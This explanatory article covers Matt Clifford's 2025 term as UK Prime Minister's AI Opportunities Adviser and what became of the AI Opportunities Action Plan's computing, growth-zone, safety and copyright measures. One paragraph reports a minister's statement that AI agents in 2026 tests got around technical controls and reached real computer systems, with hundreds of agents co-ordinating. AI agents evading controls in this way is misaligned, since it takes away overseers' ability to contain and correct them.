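# Matt Clifford as the UK Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, January to July 2025

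## The adviser's post: appointment, duties and departure

Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur and investor, was the British Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser from 13 January to the end of July 2025. He held the unpaid post under Keir Starmer, whose Labour government had come to power in July 2024. The job was to help ministers carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan (the Plan), Clifford's own report of 50 recommendations on how the country should build and use artificial intelligence. The government published the Plan and announced the appointment on the same day.

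Clifford already held two other positions when he became adviser, and he kept both. One was at Entrepreneurs First, an investment firm he co-founded in 2011 that backs new technology companies and, according to ITPro's *UK government launches AI ‘action plan’ to drive national adoption*, specialises in university spin-offs. He had also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, since 2022. ARIA is modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency, but has a far smaller budget. At a hearing recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the MP Chi Onwurah compared ARIA's £1 billion over five years with DARPA's $4 billion a year.

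### Earlier roles in government

Clifford first worked for Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister. In August 2023 Sunak made him his representative to the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced AI that Britain hosted that November. The day after that role ended, Clifford joined the advisory board of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their dangers. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry responsible for AI policy. The department's register, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, as updated in February 2025, lists the dates of all four of his AI roles.

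| Role | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister's Representative to the AI Safety Summit | 1 August 2023 | 2 November 2023 |
| Member of the AI Safety Institute Advisory Board | 3 November 2023 | Ongoing |
| Lead Reviewer of the AI Opportunities Action Plan | 22 July 2024 | 3 September 2024 |
| Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser | 13 January 2025 | 12 January 2026 (planned) |

Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary in the new Labour government, chose Clifford to lead work on the Plan, as UKAuthority's *DSIT announces work on action plan for AI* reported. The review took six weeks, but the Plan was not published for more than four months after that. In February 2025 an MP asked whether the department had edited the text in the meantime. Feryal Clark, a junior DSIT minister, replied that the Plan was "an independent report" and that Clifford had "regularly updated ministers on progress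 before submitting the final plan", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. Clifford was therefore in regular contact with ministers well before he became their adviser.

### Terms of the appointment

The official notice, *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025), is short. Clifford would report directly to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and would work closely with DSIT's AI Opportunities Unit, a team of civil servants that the department had set up to put the Plan into effect. The notice listed four duties:

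- advising on policies to help the British AI sector grow and to spread the use of AI through the economy
- advising on ways to attract "top talent and leading entrepreneurs" to the UK
- serving in an "ambassadorial role" for AI, both within government and in dealings with outsiders such as the leading AI firms
- advising on how the UK should strengthen its "sovereign AI capability", broadly meaning AI capacity under national control.

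Three of the four duties are to advise and the fourth is to represent. None involves making decisions, which is the main difference between this post and a minister's. A British minister takes decisions in a department's name and answers for them in Parliament. Civil servants also advise, but they run teams, manage budgets and carry out ministers' decisions, under a code that requires political impartiality. Clifford could recommend a policy, bring companies and officials together, and put a case to the Prime Minister without going through a department's hierarchy. Only a minister could adopt the policy, and officials would have to deliver it. Clifford also accepted conditions meant to prevent conflicts of interest, including a bar on taking part in public procurement decisions.

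Some officials evidently worked with Clifford day to day, although the notice gave the adviser no budget and no formal authority over them. The notice described the job as "bringing together a team across No10 and DSIT", and Clifford thanked "my teams in government" when announcing the departure.

The post's legal category was also unclear at first. Three days after the appointment, an MP asked whether Clifford was a direct ministerial appointment or an unpaid special adviser, and whether he had declared any political activity. Ministers choose direct appointees personally, usually without open competition. British prime ministers and cabinet ministers also employ special advisers, political appointees who count as temporary civil servants and have their own code of conduct. In a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025), Clark said the government had "directly appointed"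 Clifford to an unpaid role, but did not mention special advisers or political activity. The front page of the register, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024), is more definite, describing him as "a ministerial direct appointee" of the Technology Secretary. This is the better reading of the post, and the category affects what the public can find out about it.

### What the public record shows

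Very little of what Clifford did as adviser is on the public record. DSIT (2025) lists its ministers' meetings with outside organisations from January to March 2025. The first entries show that Kyle met Anthropic, AMD and Microsoft on 6 January, a week before Clifford's appointment, and Google the next day, each time to discuss the objectives of the Plan. The list gives the minister, date, outside party and purpose of each meeting, but has no column for advisers who attended.

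DSIT's release on special advisers covers gifts, hospitality and meetings with senior media figures, but not meetings with companies. If Clifford met an AI company without a minister present, neither publication would show it, whichever category of adviser he belonged to. This gap matters because contact with leading AI companies was one of his four duties.

Parliament's records add little about Clifford's work as adviser. He gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023, a few days after the summit, and the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) lists him as Sunak's summit representative, alongside a senior DSIT official. He appeared again on 3 September 2025, about five weeks after leaving the adviser's post, as chair of ARIA at a hearing about its work. He mentioned his advisory work in only one sentence of his introduction, telling MPs of "the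 opportunity to serve both this Government and the previous one". He appeared at neither session as AI Opportunities Adviser. The official pages on the post record no speeches or visits, although the ambassadorial duty must have involved some.

On 5 June 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that implementation of the Plan was "well under way". The minister said the government had opened applications for AI Growth Zones, held the first meeting of the AI Energy Council and signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 5th June 2025*, 2025). Departments did this work while Clifford was adviser, and nothing published shows which items would have gone differently without him.

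People who followed the field still thought Clifford had a lot of influence. UKTN's *Matt Clifford to step back as Prime Minister’s AI advisor* called him one of the government's most important industry representatives since the summit. Maria Luciana, an AI research associate at Cambridge quoted by The Stack, described him as the "public face of UK AI globally". Both descriptions concern his standing, which outsiders can see more easily than the advice he gave.

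### Departure

Clifford announced on LinkedIn in June 2025 that he would leave at the end of July for personal and family reasons. He would remain chair of ARIA and of Entrepreneurs First, where the register had still listed him as chief executive in February. He wrote that he had five weeks left and was "extremely ambitious" about what the team could do in that time. A government spokesperson said Starmer had thanked him for his work. Health Tech World's *UK AI adviser to step down after six months* reported that Clifford was on good terms with Number 10 and might return to help the government later.

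Accounts differ on how long Clifford had served. Nugent (2025), in *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister’s advisor on AI*, wrote that he left "six months after taking on the job". Hersey (2025), in *UK prime minister’s national AI blueprint advisor Matt Clifford steps down*, reported that Clifford spoke of a year-long "tour of duty", and Research Live's *Government’s AI adviser to depart for personal reasons* described this as "a year in post".

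The register's dates explain the difference. Clifford held the advisory post for six and a half months, from 13 January to the end of July 2025. The year Clifford had in mind almost certainly began on 22 July 2024, when Clifford started work on the Plan, a year and a few days before the end of July 2025. Both counts are fair, but Research Live's wording is wrong because Clifford was not in the adviser's post for a year. The year was not one continuous appointment either. Between 3 September 2024 and 13 January 2025, the register shows only the seat on AISI's advisory board. The adviser's term was planned to run to 12 January 2026, so Clifford left a little past the halfway point.

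The government had no successor ready when the news broke. Luciana told The Stack that the departure exposed "just how fragile the current architecture is". The criticism had some merit, since Clifford had written the Plan, was its chief advocate inside government and held no office that would automatically pass to someone else. The Plan's funding was more secure, because it did not depend on who advised the Prime Minister. About a week before Clifford announced he was leaving, the government had set aside £2 billion for the Plan in its spending review, which fixes departments' budgets for several years.

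### Jade Leung's succession

On 15 August 2025, after a vacancy of about two weeks, the government named Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, as the Prime Minister's new AI adviser. Leung had been governance lead at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until 2023 (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Before that she had helped to found GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI. Her publications listed in GovAI's *Jade Leung* include papers on regulating the most capable models and testing them for extreme risks. In a comment quoted by BusinessCloud, Clifford welcomed the choice as "a major upgrade on the last AI adviser".

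Leung, like Clifford, reported to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, but her brief was different. Her title no longer included the word "Opportunities", and under the notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she was to help the country "unlock the benefits and prepare for the impacts of transformative AI". Clifford's four duties had concerned growth, talent, representation and national capability, with no mention of preparing for AI's effects. Leung's notice did not list duties or mention the Plan. She was also to divide her time between Number 10 and AISI, the body that tested AI, which she helped to run.

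Leung's brief still included economic growth, and Clifford had sat on AISI's board since its first days, so the contrast between them was limited. When Leung stepped down in 2026, the AI minister credited her with, among other things, "establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK", a scheme that had opened for applications while Clifford was adviser. The adviser's work on the Plan evidently continued under Leung, though her remit was worded differently.

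### The post after the change of Prime Minister

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and reorganised the government's work on AI within days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*, reported that Burnham had abolished DSIT and folded most of it into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Kanishka Narayan, until then a junior minister, became the first AI minister to attend cabinet. On 24 July the government launched the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, a unit at the centre of government. Its "fundamental purpose" would be "the direction and implementation of the government's strategy on AI", according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government as Lord Vallance* (2026). Responsibility for AISI also moved to the centre of government.

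The Taskforce took over much of what Starmer had asked Clifford to do, and its leaders have more formal power than he had. Narayan leads it as a minister. Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser and science minister, chairs it and reports directly to the Prime Minister, as Clifford had. In August the government appointed a civil servant, Ollie Ilott, as the director general in charge, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). In 2025 one unpaid adviser had been expected to push the Plan through Whitehall with the help of a unit in DSIT. The new arrangement also partly answers Luciana's complaint, because it can keep working if any one of these people leaves.

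Burnham kept the adviser's post, but it soon became vacant. On 23 September 2026 the government announced that Leung would step back from her full-time roles, as adviser and at AISI, at the end of the month for personal reasons. She would become Vice-Chair of AISI, a title the 2025 register had also given Clifford, and Security Advisor to the Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute and Security* (2026) said a new adviser would be appointed "in due course". A month later Burnham was still looking for one. EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, described a job in the Number 10 policy unit that involved preparing for AI's effects on employment, particularly for new graduates in professional services, and advising on the most advanced models and on AI in public services.

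## What the government agreed to and what was built

The 50 recommendations in Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) fall into three parts. Recommendations 1 to 30 cover what Clifford called the foundations of AI: computing power, data, skilled people and regulation. Recommendations 31 to 49 cover the adoption of AI by public services and businesses. Recommendation 50, the only one in the part on home-grown AI, proposes a state unit to help British companies compete with the world's leading AI developers, so that the country would be "an AI maker, not an AI taker".

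### How many recommendations the government accepted

The table in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025) marks 47 of the 50 recommendations "Agree" and two "Partially agree". Recommendation 24, on copyright, has no verdict, only a note that the government had launched a consultation. People often say that the government accepted all 50. Starmer encouraged that reading in his foreword to the response, where he wrote that he was "happy to endorse" the Plan and "take the recommendations forward".

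Recommendation 13 was one of two that the government partially agreed to. Clifford wanted a copyright-cleared collection of British media that AI developers around the world could license as training data. He suggested the BBC and the British Library as possible partners. Two departments offered to talk to industry and other organisations about what role the government might play.

The other was recommendation 21, on visas for AI graduates. Clifford pointed out that graduates of some leading institutions, including the Indian Institutes of Technology, did not qualify for Britain's High Potential Individual visa, and he wanted new routes for them. The government replied that they could already apply for several other visas, and left any further measures to its forthcoming Industrial Strategy.

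The government's promises varied widely in strength, even where its response was "agree". Some were firm, such as the promise to appoint an AI lead for each of its five "missions", or main policy goals. In other cases the government promised less than the recommendation it had agreed with.

| No. | What Clifford recommended | What the government promised after "Agree" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A long-term plan for AI infrastructure, backed by a ten-year investment commitment | A computing strategy in spring 2025 and a ten-year "roadmap" |
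| 7 | Rapid selection of at least five valuable public datasets to open to AI researchers | To "explore how it will take forward this recommendation" |
| 36 | Help with hiring AI specialists, including pay of at least 75% of the private-sector rate | To build on existing hiring work, with no mention of pay |
| 39 | A service to expand successful pilots, with central funding | To "scope the development" of such a service |
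| 50 | A unit that could, among other things, invest directly in AI companies | A "function" to partner with AI companies, with no mention of direct investment |

DSIT gave the same reply, word for word, to recommendation 7 and the five other recommendations about the National Data Library, a planned service for sharing public data. It answered "Agree" to all six, but committed to little more than publishing further details by summer 2025.

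Some of this caution was reasonable. Departments would not know their budgets until the spending review later in 2025, so in January they could hardly promise ten years of investment or higher salaries. It was also sensible to start by exploring an idea when nobody had worked out its cost. But a reader who saw only the verdicts would greatly overestimate what the government had committed to.

### Public supercomputers

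The government's firmest large promise was to expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers, businesses and public bodies. It accepted Clifford's recommendation to increase AIRR's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. Clifford argued that this need not cost twenty times as much. The Plan assumes in a footnote that by 2030 each pound spent on AI chips will buy eight times as much computing. If so, chips with twenty times the capacity would cost about two and a half times the original outlay at 2030 prices, though any bought earlier would cost more.

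The AIRR existed before the Plan. Its first stage was a £250 million investment in two machines, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). The Plan added a target for expanding it. In 2025 the government repeated the target in its UK Compute Roadmap, the strategy it had promised under recommendation 1, and pledged more than £1 billion towards meeting it. The roadmap also included a new supercomputer in Edinburgh. Labour and the Conservatives argued at length about whether the previous government had ever funded that machine.

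### Culham, the first AI Growth Zone

Clifford wanted private companies to provide most of the country's new computing power, so Recommendation 4 proposed AI Growth Zones, where data centre developers would get planning decisions and access to electricity faster. He suggested Culham, in Oxfordshire, as a possible pilot site. Culham has spare land and a strong grid connection, and is the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), the public body that researches nuclear fusion.

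The government named Culham as the first zone on the day it published the Plan, "subject to the agreement of a public-private partnership" that benefited the local area, fusion research and the country's AI infrastructure. A private partner would build one of Britain's largest AI data centres, starting with 100 megawatts (MW) of capacity and planned to reach 500MW. The government said the search for that partner would start in spring 2025.

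UKAEA took the first step on 14 February 2025 by publishing a procurement notice, *Mission Led AI Data Centre and a Strategic Investment Partnership Funder* (2025). This was a "prior information notice", which public bodies use to gauge companies' interest before opening a competition. UKAEA offered about 10 acres of land and 100MW of power. It expected up to 20MW of the data centre's capacity, or equivalent services, to be available for fusion and other research. It planned to publish a contract notice, the usual start of a formal competition, on 1 May.

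By August, just after Clifford had left, UKAEA was still collecting expressions of interest. The February notice had described two opportunities, one to develop the data centre and one to fund the growth of the whole campus. The *Invitation to Express Interest*, open from 12 August to 15 September 2025, combined them. UKAEA now wanted a long-term investment partner to plan and finance the campus, with the data centre land as the first investment. It was also considering whether to allow proposals above 100MW, up to 500MW, and expected to invite companies to the next stage in October.

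UKAEA did sign one contract connected with the data centre that September, but it hired SUB1 DCS Ltd as a consultant, not as the developer. The contract was worth £50,000 and ran for a year from 1 October 2025. SUB1's task was to "provide objective advice" on delivering the project (UKAEA, 2025).

#### The Sunrise supercomputer

On 16 March 2026 the government announced the zone's first computer, a £45 million, 1.4MW machine called Sunrise. *£45M for UK's first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy* described it as "a key first step" in establishing the zone. The energy department paid for it. According to UKAEA's *SUNRISE* page, UKAEA owns the machine and the University of Cambridge operates it. Sunrise is for fusion research, including simulations of plasma, the extremely hot gas inside a fusion reactor, and studies of reactor materials and fuel.

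Sunrise is much smaller than the data centre the government had promised. Its 1.4MW is about one-seventieth of 100MW and less than 0.3% of 500MW. Even the 20MW that UKAEA hoped to secure for research would be about 14 times as large. *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (Euronews, 2026) equates 90MW of continuous use with the consumption of about 315,000 typical British homes. At that rate, Sunrise would use as much electricity as about 4,900 homes, and a 100MW data centre as much as 350,000.

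The two projects also serve different purposes. Clifford wanted growth zones to attract private investment in privately owned data centres. Sunrise is a public research machine, so it may be very useful to fusion scientists without helping to get the private data centre built.

Sunrise works, but it is less clear whether researchers can use it yet. The machine ranked 67th in the June 2026 TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, so it had run the list's benchmark test by then. The government had aimed to have it operating in June, but *£45 million 'Sunrise' AI supercomputer to power new AI Growth Zone* (2026), on Culham's website, gives October. UKAEA's business plan for 2026 to 2029, published in July, still listed starting operations as a task for the financial year ending in March 2027.

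In September 2026, UKAEA announced an agreement with an American laboratory to explore connecting Sunrise to the laboratory's AI system (*UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic*, 2026). UKAEA did not say then that Sunrise had entered service, and it does not appear to have said so by early December 2026.

UKAEA does not appear to have signed a partner for the data centre either, as its business plan names none. The plan allocates £125 million of public money to the Culham zone, of which £45 million is for Sunrise and £80 million is for other research computing and preparations for later AI projects. In the plan, UKAEA also schedules a new high-voltage substation for 2027/28 and expects the site's new grid infrastructure to be fully operational in 2028/29. Almost two years after the government promised a 100MW data centre at Culham, it is therefore probably still some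 years away.

### The other growth zones

Some later zones have moved faster. In December 2025 ministers confirmed they had established three zones, and Digital Watch's *UK ministers advance energy plans for AI expansion* mentions recent announcements in North East England, North Wales and South Wales. The government offered the zones quicker grid access, fast-track planning for critical projects, and cheaper electricity where there is a surplus. It also promised a scheme to share benefits with local people.

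Lanarkshire, in Scotland, is the clearest contrast with Culham because it has a named developer with finance in place, which Culham still seems to lack. In August 2026 the government announced £300 million of investment in Lanarkshire and said the zone would support more than 3,400 jobs (Cabinet Office, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, 2026). The money is a loan from a group of banks and other lenders to DataVita, a Scottish company building two data centres (Telecompaper, *DataVita secures GBP 300 mln for data centres*).

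The National Wealth Fund, a state-owned investor, guaranteed £202 million, about two-thirds of the loan, so private lenders did not take on all the risk. Clifford had argued that growth zones would draw in private capital, and the one in Lanarkshire has done so with substantial public backing.

### The AI Energy Council

Electricity is the main obstacle to building large data centres in Britain. The government created an AI Energy Council to bring ministers together with the companies that supply electricity and those that want to buy large amounts of it. None of Clifford's 50 recommendations mentions the council, which the government added in its response.

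Two cabinet ministers, the Technology Secretary and the Energy Secretary, were to chair the Council jointly. The government's *AI Energy Council* page lists 15 organisations that attend:

- **Regulation and networks:** Ofgem, the energy regulator; the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which plans and balances the electricity system; National Grid; and the Energy Networks Association
- **Energy companies and related bodies:** EDF Energy, Scottish Power, the Nuclear Industry Association and the Centre for Net Zero
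- **Technology, data centres and investment:** Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Arm, Equinix and Brookfield
- **Public research funding:** ARIA, which Clifford chaired.

The same page lists five areas of work. The first two are forecasting how much energy AI will need and getting power to data centres, through the grid or from equipment on site. The Council also discusses how to make AI more sustainable, how energy companies can use AI, and how businesses can buy electricity directly from generators under long-term contracts.

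Under its terms of reference, *AI Energy Council* (2025), the council advises the government, meets every quarter and does not pay its members. It cannot approve a power station or move a project up the queue for a grid connection. Its term lasts 12 months, after which the chairs decide whether to renew it. The published arrangements are out of date because one of the two chairs' posts ended with DSIT.

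#### Clifford at the Council

The *AI Energy Council minutes* (2025) are a rare public record of Clifford at work as adviser. They list him first among the officials at the Council's first meeting, on 8 April 2025, separately from the ministers and outside guests. Peter Kyle and Ed Miliband, the Energy Secretary, chaired the meeting. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, told the meeting that power demand from AI models could reach tens of gigawatts (GW, each 1,000MW) by 2030. Members then discussed grid connections for the growth zones and agreed to look at which sites would be suitable and how data centres could pay for themselves.

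Clifford also attended the second meeting, on 30 June, a month before he left. According to the *AI Energy Council minutes* (2025), NESO said that data centres' demand for electricity could triple by 2030, to about 7% of the national total. It also showed a map on which the north of Scotland had room for new connections while the south-east of England was heavily congested. This helps to explain why the government looked well beyond southern England for later zones. The minutes of both meetings summarise the discussion without recording anything Clifford said, so his influence can't be judged from them.

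#### The queue for electricity

The problem looked no smaller a year later. At the Council's meeting on 13 April 2026, officials reported that projects wanting 125GW of electricity were waiting for a grid connection, nearly three times Britain's peak demand of about 45GW. According to the *AI Energy Council minutes* (2026), some of the applications were speculative, with no credible prospect of going ahead, but officials still expected substantial genuine demand to remain once they had removed those.

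The government's plans were much smaller than the queue. The government was working towards 6GW of data centre capacity by 2030, equivalent to 60 sites of the size first promised at Culham. NESO thought 6GW was manageable but said anything beyond it would need more work.

Officials suggested that data centres could fit onto the grid sooner if they agreed to use less power at difficult times. They were considering three ways to arrange this:

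- cutting data centres' supply during emergencies
- offering connections that allow interruptions under conditions agreed in advance
- paying operators that volunteer to reduce their use.

Companies preferred the voluntary option. They said many of their customers expect round-the-clock service, and that interruptible connections could put off investors and leave data centres dependent on diesel generators. Others at the meeting warned that flexibility should not replace building reliable power stations.

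The Council has given ministers a clearer account of the problem, and the government has since proposed ways to discourage speculative applications and reserve grid capacity for important projects, but developers are still waiting for power. In September 2026 Euronews reported that a British start-up's planned AI supercomputer, which could grow from 50MW to 90MW, might not get enough power until the 2030s.

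### The January 2026 scorecard

A year after publishing the Plan, the government issued a progress report, *One Year On*, with a dashboard. It counted 38 of the 50 actions as met.

That figure measures whether the government did what it had said it would do, as judged by the government itself. It is a fair guide to how busy departments had been, but not to how far AI had changed public services or the economy. Many of the promises were modest. DSIT could keep its promise on recommendation 39, for example, by scoping a service to expand successful pilots, whether or not any pilot ever expanded. It could meet much of its commitment on recommendation 1 by publishing the Compute Roadmap, which is a real achievement but adds no computing power by itself.

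Later evidence concerns individual projects. In November 2026 the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published a study of the AIRR by the consultancy London Economics. Salmon reports that the study covers how the government set up the supercomputers and their first period of operation. Later evaluators can use it as a baseline for judging the twentyfold expansion, which the government has until 2030 to complete.

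## Criticism over AI safety and copyright

In the Plan, Clifford treated risk mainly as a question of how much Britain should invest. He wrote that nobody could be certain how AI would develop, but that the risks of "underinvesting and underpreparing" seemed much greater than those of the opposite mistake. If progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from existing AI, new infrastructure and skilled workers. If progress continued and Britain had no stake in it, other countries would make the important decisions. He called this a "crucial asymmetric bet". In this argument, he compared spending too much with spending too little, but did not consider the harm that AI itself might do.

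Clifford addressed that harm in a separate part on regulation. He wrote that the government had to protect people from the most significant risks, but "without blocking the path towards AI's transformative potential". Two of his recommendations in that part directly concern safety.

Recommendation 23 was to keep funding and expanding AISI's research, including its tests of advanced models. Clifford also thought it "essential to act quickly" to clarify how the government would regulate frontier models, the most capable ones. He wanted any new rules to preserve the trust AISI had built with AI companies.

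Recommendation 28 was more contentious. Britain has no single AI regulator, so existing bodies apply their own rules to AI in fields such as medicine and finance. Clifford wanted every regulator to report annually on how it had helped AI-driven innovation. He suggested considering a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" if the evidence showed that regulators still lacked the incentive to promote innovation. That body could license trials of AI products, overriding a sector regulator's rules, and would take on liability for the risks. Clifford proposed starting with small pilots. The UK government agreed to the recommendation but softened its main demand, saying departments would "request" reports, and only from regulators with significant AI activities.

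### The safety critics and their targets

The best-known criticism of Clifford himself came before the Plan. In 2024 the Financial Times reported complaints that he had too much influence over AI policy for someone unelected. Some of these critics thought he cared too much about safety, in the sense of catastrophic risks, and too little about bias, inaccuracy or the economic benefits of AI. Another critic, quoted anonymously in ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*, complained more about his influence than about neglect of safety, and found it "puzzling" that he could go from running the AI Safety Summit to "basically crafting the government's AI strategy".

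After the Plan was published, critics focused on its contents. In *Unpacking the UK’s AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the law firm Hogan Lovells saw a change of tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". Rogoyski (2025) welcomed the Plan in *The UK government wants to unleash AI’s huge potential* but warned of its implications for safety and privacy. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, stressed that AI in public services "will have real-world impacts on people" (quoted by IFOW, a research institute on the future of work). Marcus was concerned with how public bodies would use AI rather than with losing control of a very powerful model.

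Other criticism targeted ministers. In February 2025, a month after Clifford's appointment, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. Critch and Luke examined this decision as part of the government's growth strategy in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*. Ministers renamed AISI the same month and gave it closer links with defence and intelligence bodies and a new team to study criminal misuse, according to a statement published by UK Parliament. Nothing published shows what Clifford advised on either decision.

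According to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, said the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relied on voluntary safeguards that were "imperfect and fragile". ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass people and escape their control. It has directed its campaign at legislators and drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* for Parliament.

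Few safety advocates, if any, seem to have criticised Clifford by name while he was adviser. In a 2026 letter published by UK Parliament, a parliamentarian criticised him over his next job, expressing concern that he had accepted "a global lobbying role". The parliamentarian also asked ministers whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

### Clifford's record on safety

Clifford's record on AI safety was a good answer to anyone who thought he ignored the dangers. He designed the government taskforce that became AISI, according to his website, and was still on AISI's advisory board when he became adviser. After the 2023 summit, he told MPs that its organisers had discussed deliberate misuse but also regarded bias, discrimination, electoral interference and misinformation as "dimensions of safety", according to evidence published by UK Parliament.

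He also expected AI to advance very quickly. In a talk described in the National Science and Media Museum's *How Britain can harness the AI revolution*, he cited tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do. The best systems then succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person two hours. Clifford said the length of task they could manage was doubling every seven months and would reach a working month before the next election. He compared the trend to Covid, which also seemed small until it suddenly became large. AISI later found that the length of cyber security task that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

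Clifford argued for investment on the grounds that AI would progress rapidly, which is also a reason to want safeguards soon. The Plan addresses both, but with far more detail on investment. Funding was similarly weighted. In the June 2025 spending review, the government gave AISI £240 million, a large sum for a research body but about an eighth of the £2 billion for the Plan as a whole.

### What happened to the frontier AI bill

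Labour had promised a law on frontier AI before it published the Plan. At the 2023 summit, companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had made a non-binding agreement to let governments test their models before release. In late 2024 Peter Kyle said a bill would make such commitments legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from his department, Tech Monitor reported. The government repeated much of this in its answer to recommendation 23, with a delivery date of spring 2025.

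| Promise in January 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Confirm AISI's funding through spending reviews | Done, with £240 million in 2025 |
| Consult on a law covering the most powerful AI models | No consultation appears to have opened |
| Establish AISI as a statutory body | Not done |

AISI is not a statutory body, meaning that no act of Parliament sets its purpose and powers. Ministers can therefore change its name and priorities by announcement, as they did in February 2025, and it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Through voluntary access, AISI had still tested more than 30 frontier models by November 2025, a minister told the Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025).

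Ministers never gave a clear date for the consultation. A parliamentarian who asked for one in 2025 received only a general statement about regulation, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, contained no separate AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). That month, a minister defended the existing approach, telling MPs that many rules already applied to AI "at the point of use" and that new powers covered illegal content from chatbots (Parallel Parliament). Such rules can deal with a harmful product once people are using it, but they do much less about a model that causes damage while its developer is still testing it.

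In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister told Parliament that AI agents had got around technical controls during tests several times in the summer of 2026 and reached real computer systems. In one case, hundreds of agents had co-ordinated over several days. AISI also had an incident. Narayan said established security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. He listed £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents, but announced no frontier AI law.

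The next day the MP Alex Sobel was due to present the superintelligence bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support it but was considering narrower measures on national security. At the Labour Party conference in late September, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's AI safeguards in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. For example, the government cannot require access to a model, make companies report incidents or halt a dangerous release. The committee praised AISI's work but noted that it "is not a regulator", and that voluntary co-operation offers no guarantee when a company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe.

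Burnham took up the subject on 30 November, when AISI published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham promised a cabinet committee on AI and an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), also mentions £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence. It contains no frontier AI bill, and Burnham was still asking companies to be open with AISI.

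Clifford bears little of the blame for this delay. He asked for quick clarity on regulation, and ministers responded with a specific promise to consult and legislate, which they did not keep. The delay began while he was adviser, but only ministers could have brought a bill to Parliament.

### The copyright dispute

Recommendation 24 caused a much bigger argument. Clifford wanted Britain's rules on text and data mining (using computers to analyse large collections of material) to be "at least as competitive as the EU". Developers copy huge numbers of books, songs and pictures to train AI models. Copying a protected work normally requires permission, and Britain's exception for mining covers only non-commercial research. The EU also allows commercial mining unless the rights holder has opted out.

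Under the present law, a company needs a licence to copy a novel in Britain to train a commercial model. The novelist can refuse or ask for money, and can sue if the company copies the book anyway. The government proposed an exception that would let the company copy the novel without asking or paying, unless the novelist had opted out. Musicians would have the same problem with recordings, and copies on websites they do not control would make it worse. The exception would cover training but would not in itself entitle the company to sell copies of the novel or the song.

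Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, led much of the opposition. In Frieze's *Why Is the UK Giving Away Copyrighted Art to Silicon Valley?*, she said the terms of the opt-out were unclear and that opting out was "currently technically impossible". This was a serious objection because a right to opt out is worth little without a reliable way to use it. The Guardian's *UK copyright law consultation ‘fixed’ in favour of AI firms, peer says* (2025) reported that she also called the government's consultation "fixed" in favour of AI firms and predicted a "wholesale" transfer of wealth to them.

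Paul McCartney, Dua Lipa and Kazuo Ishiguro backed the campaign against the proposal. Google and OpenAI also opposed it, according to The Guardian's *Labour’s open door to big tech leaves critics crying foul*. AI developers had a different reason to dislike an opt-out, which would let copyright owners withhold material the companies wanted.

#### The case for changing the law

Clifford argued that uncertainty about the law was holding back both AI and the creative industries, and had "gone on too long". He pointed out that the EU had found a way to support AI while leaving creators some control.

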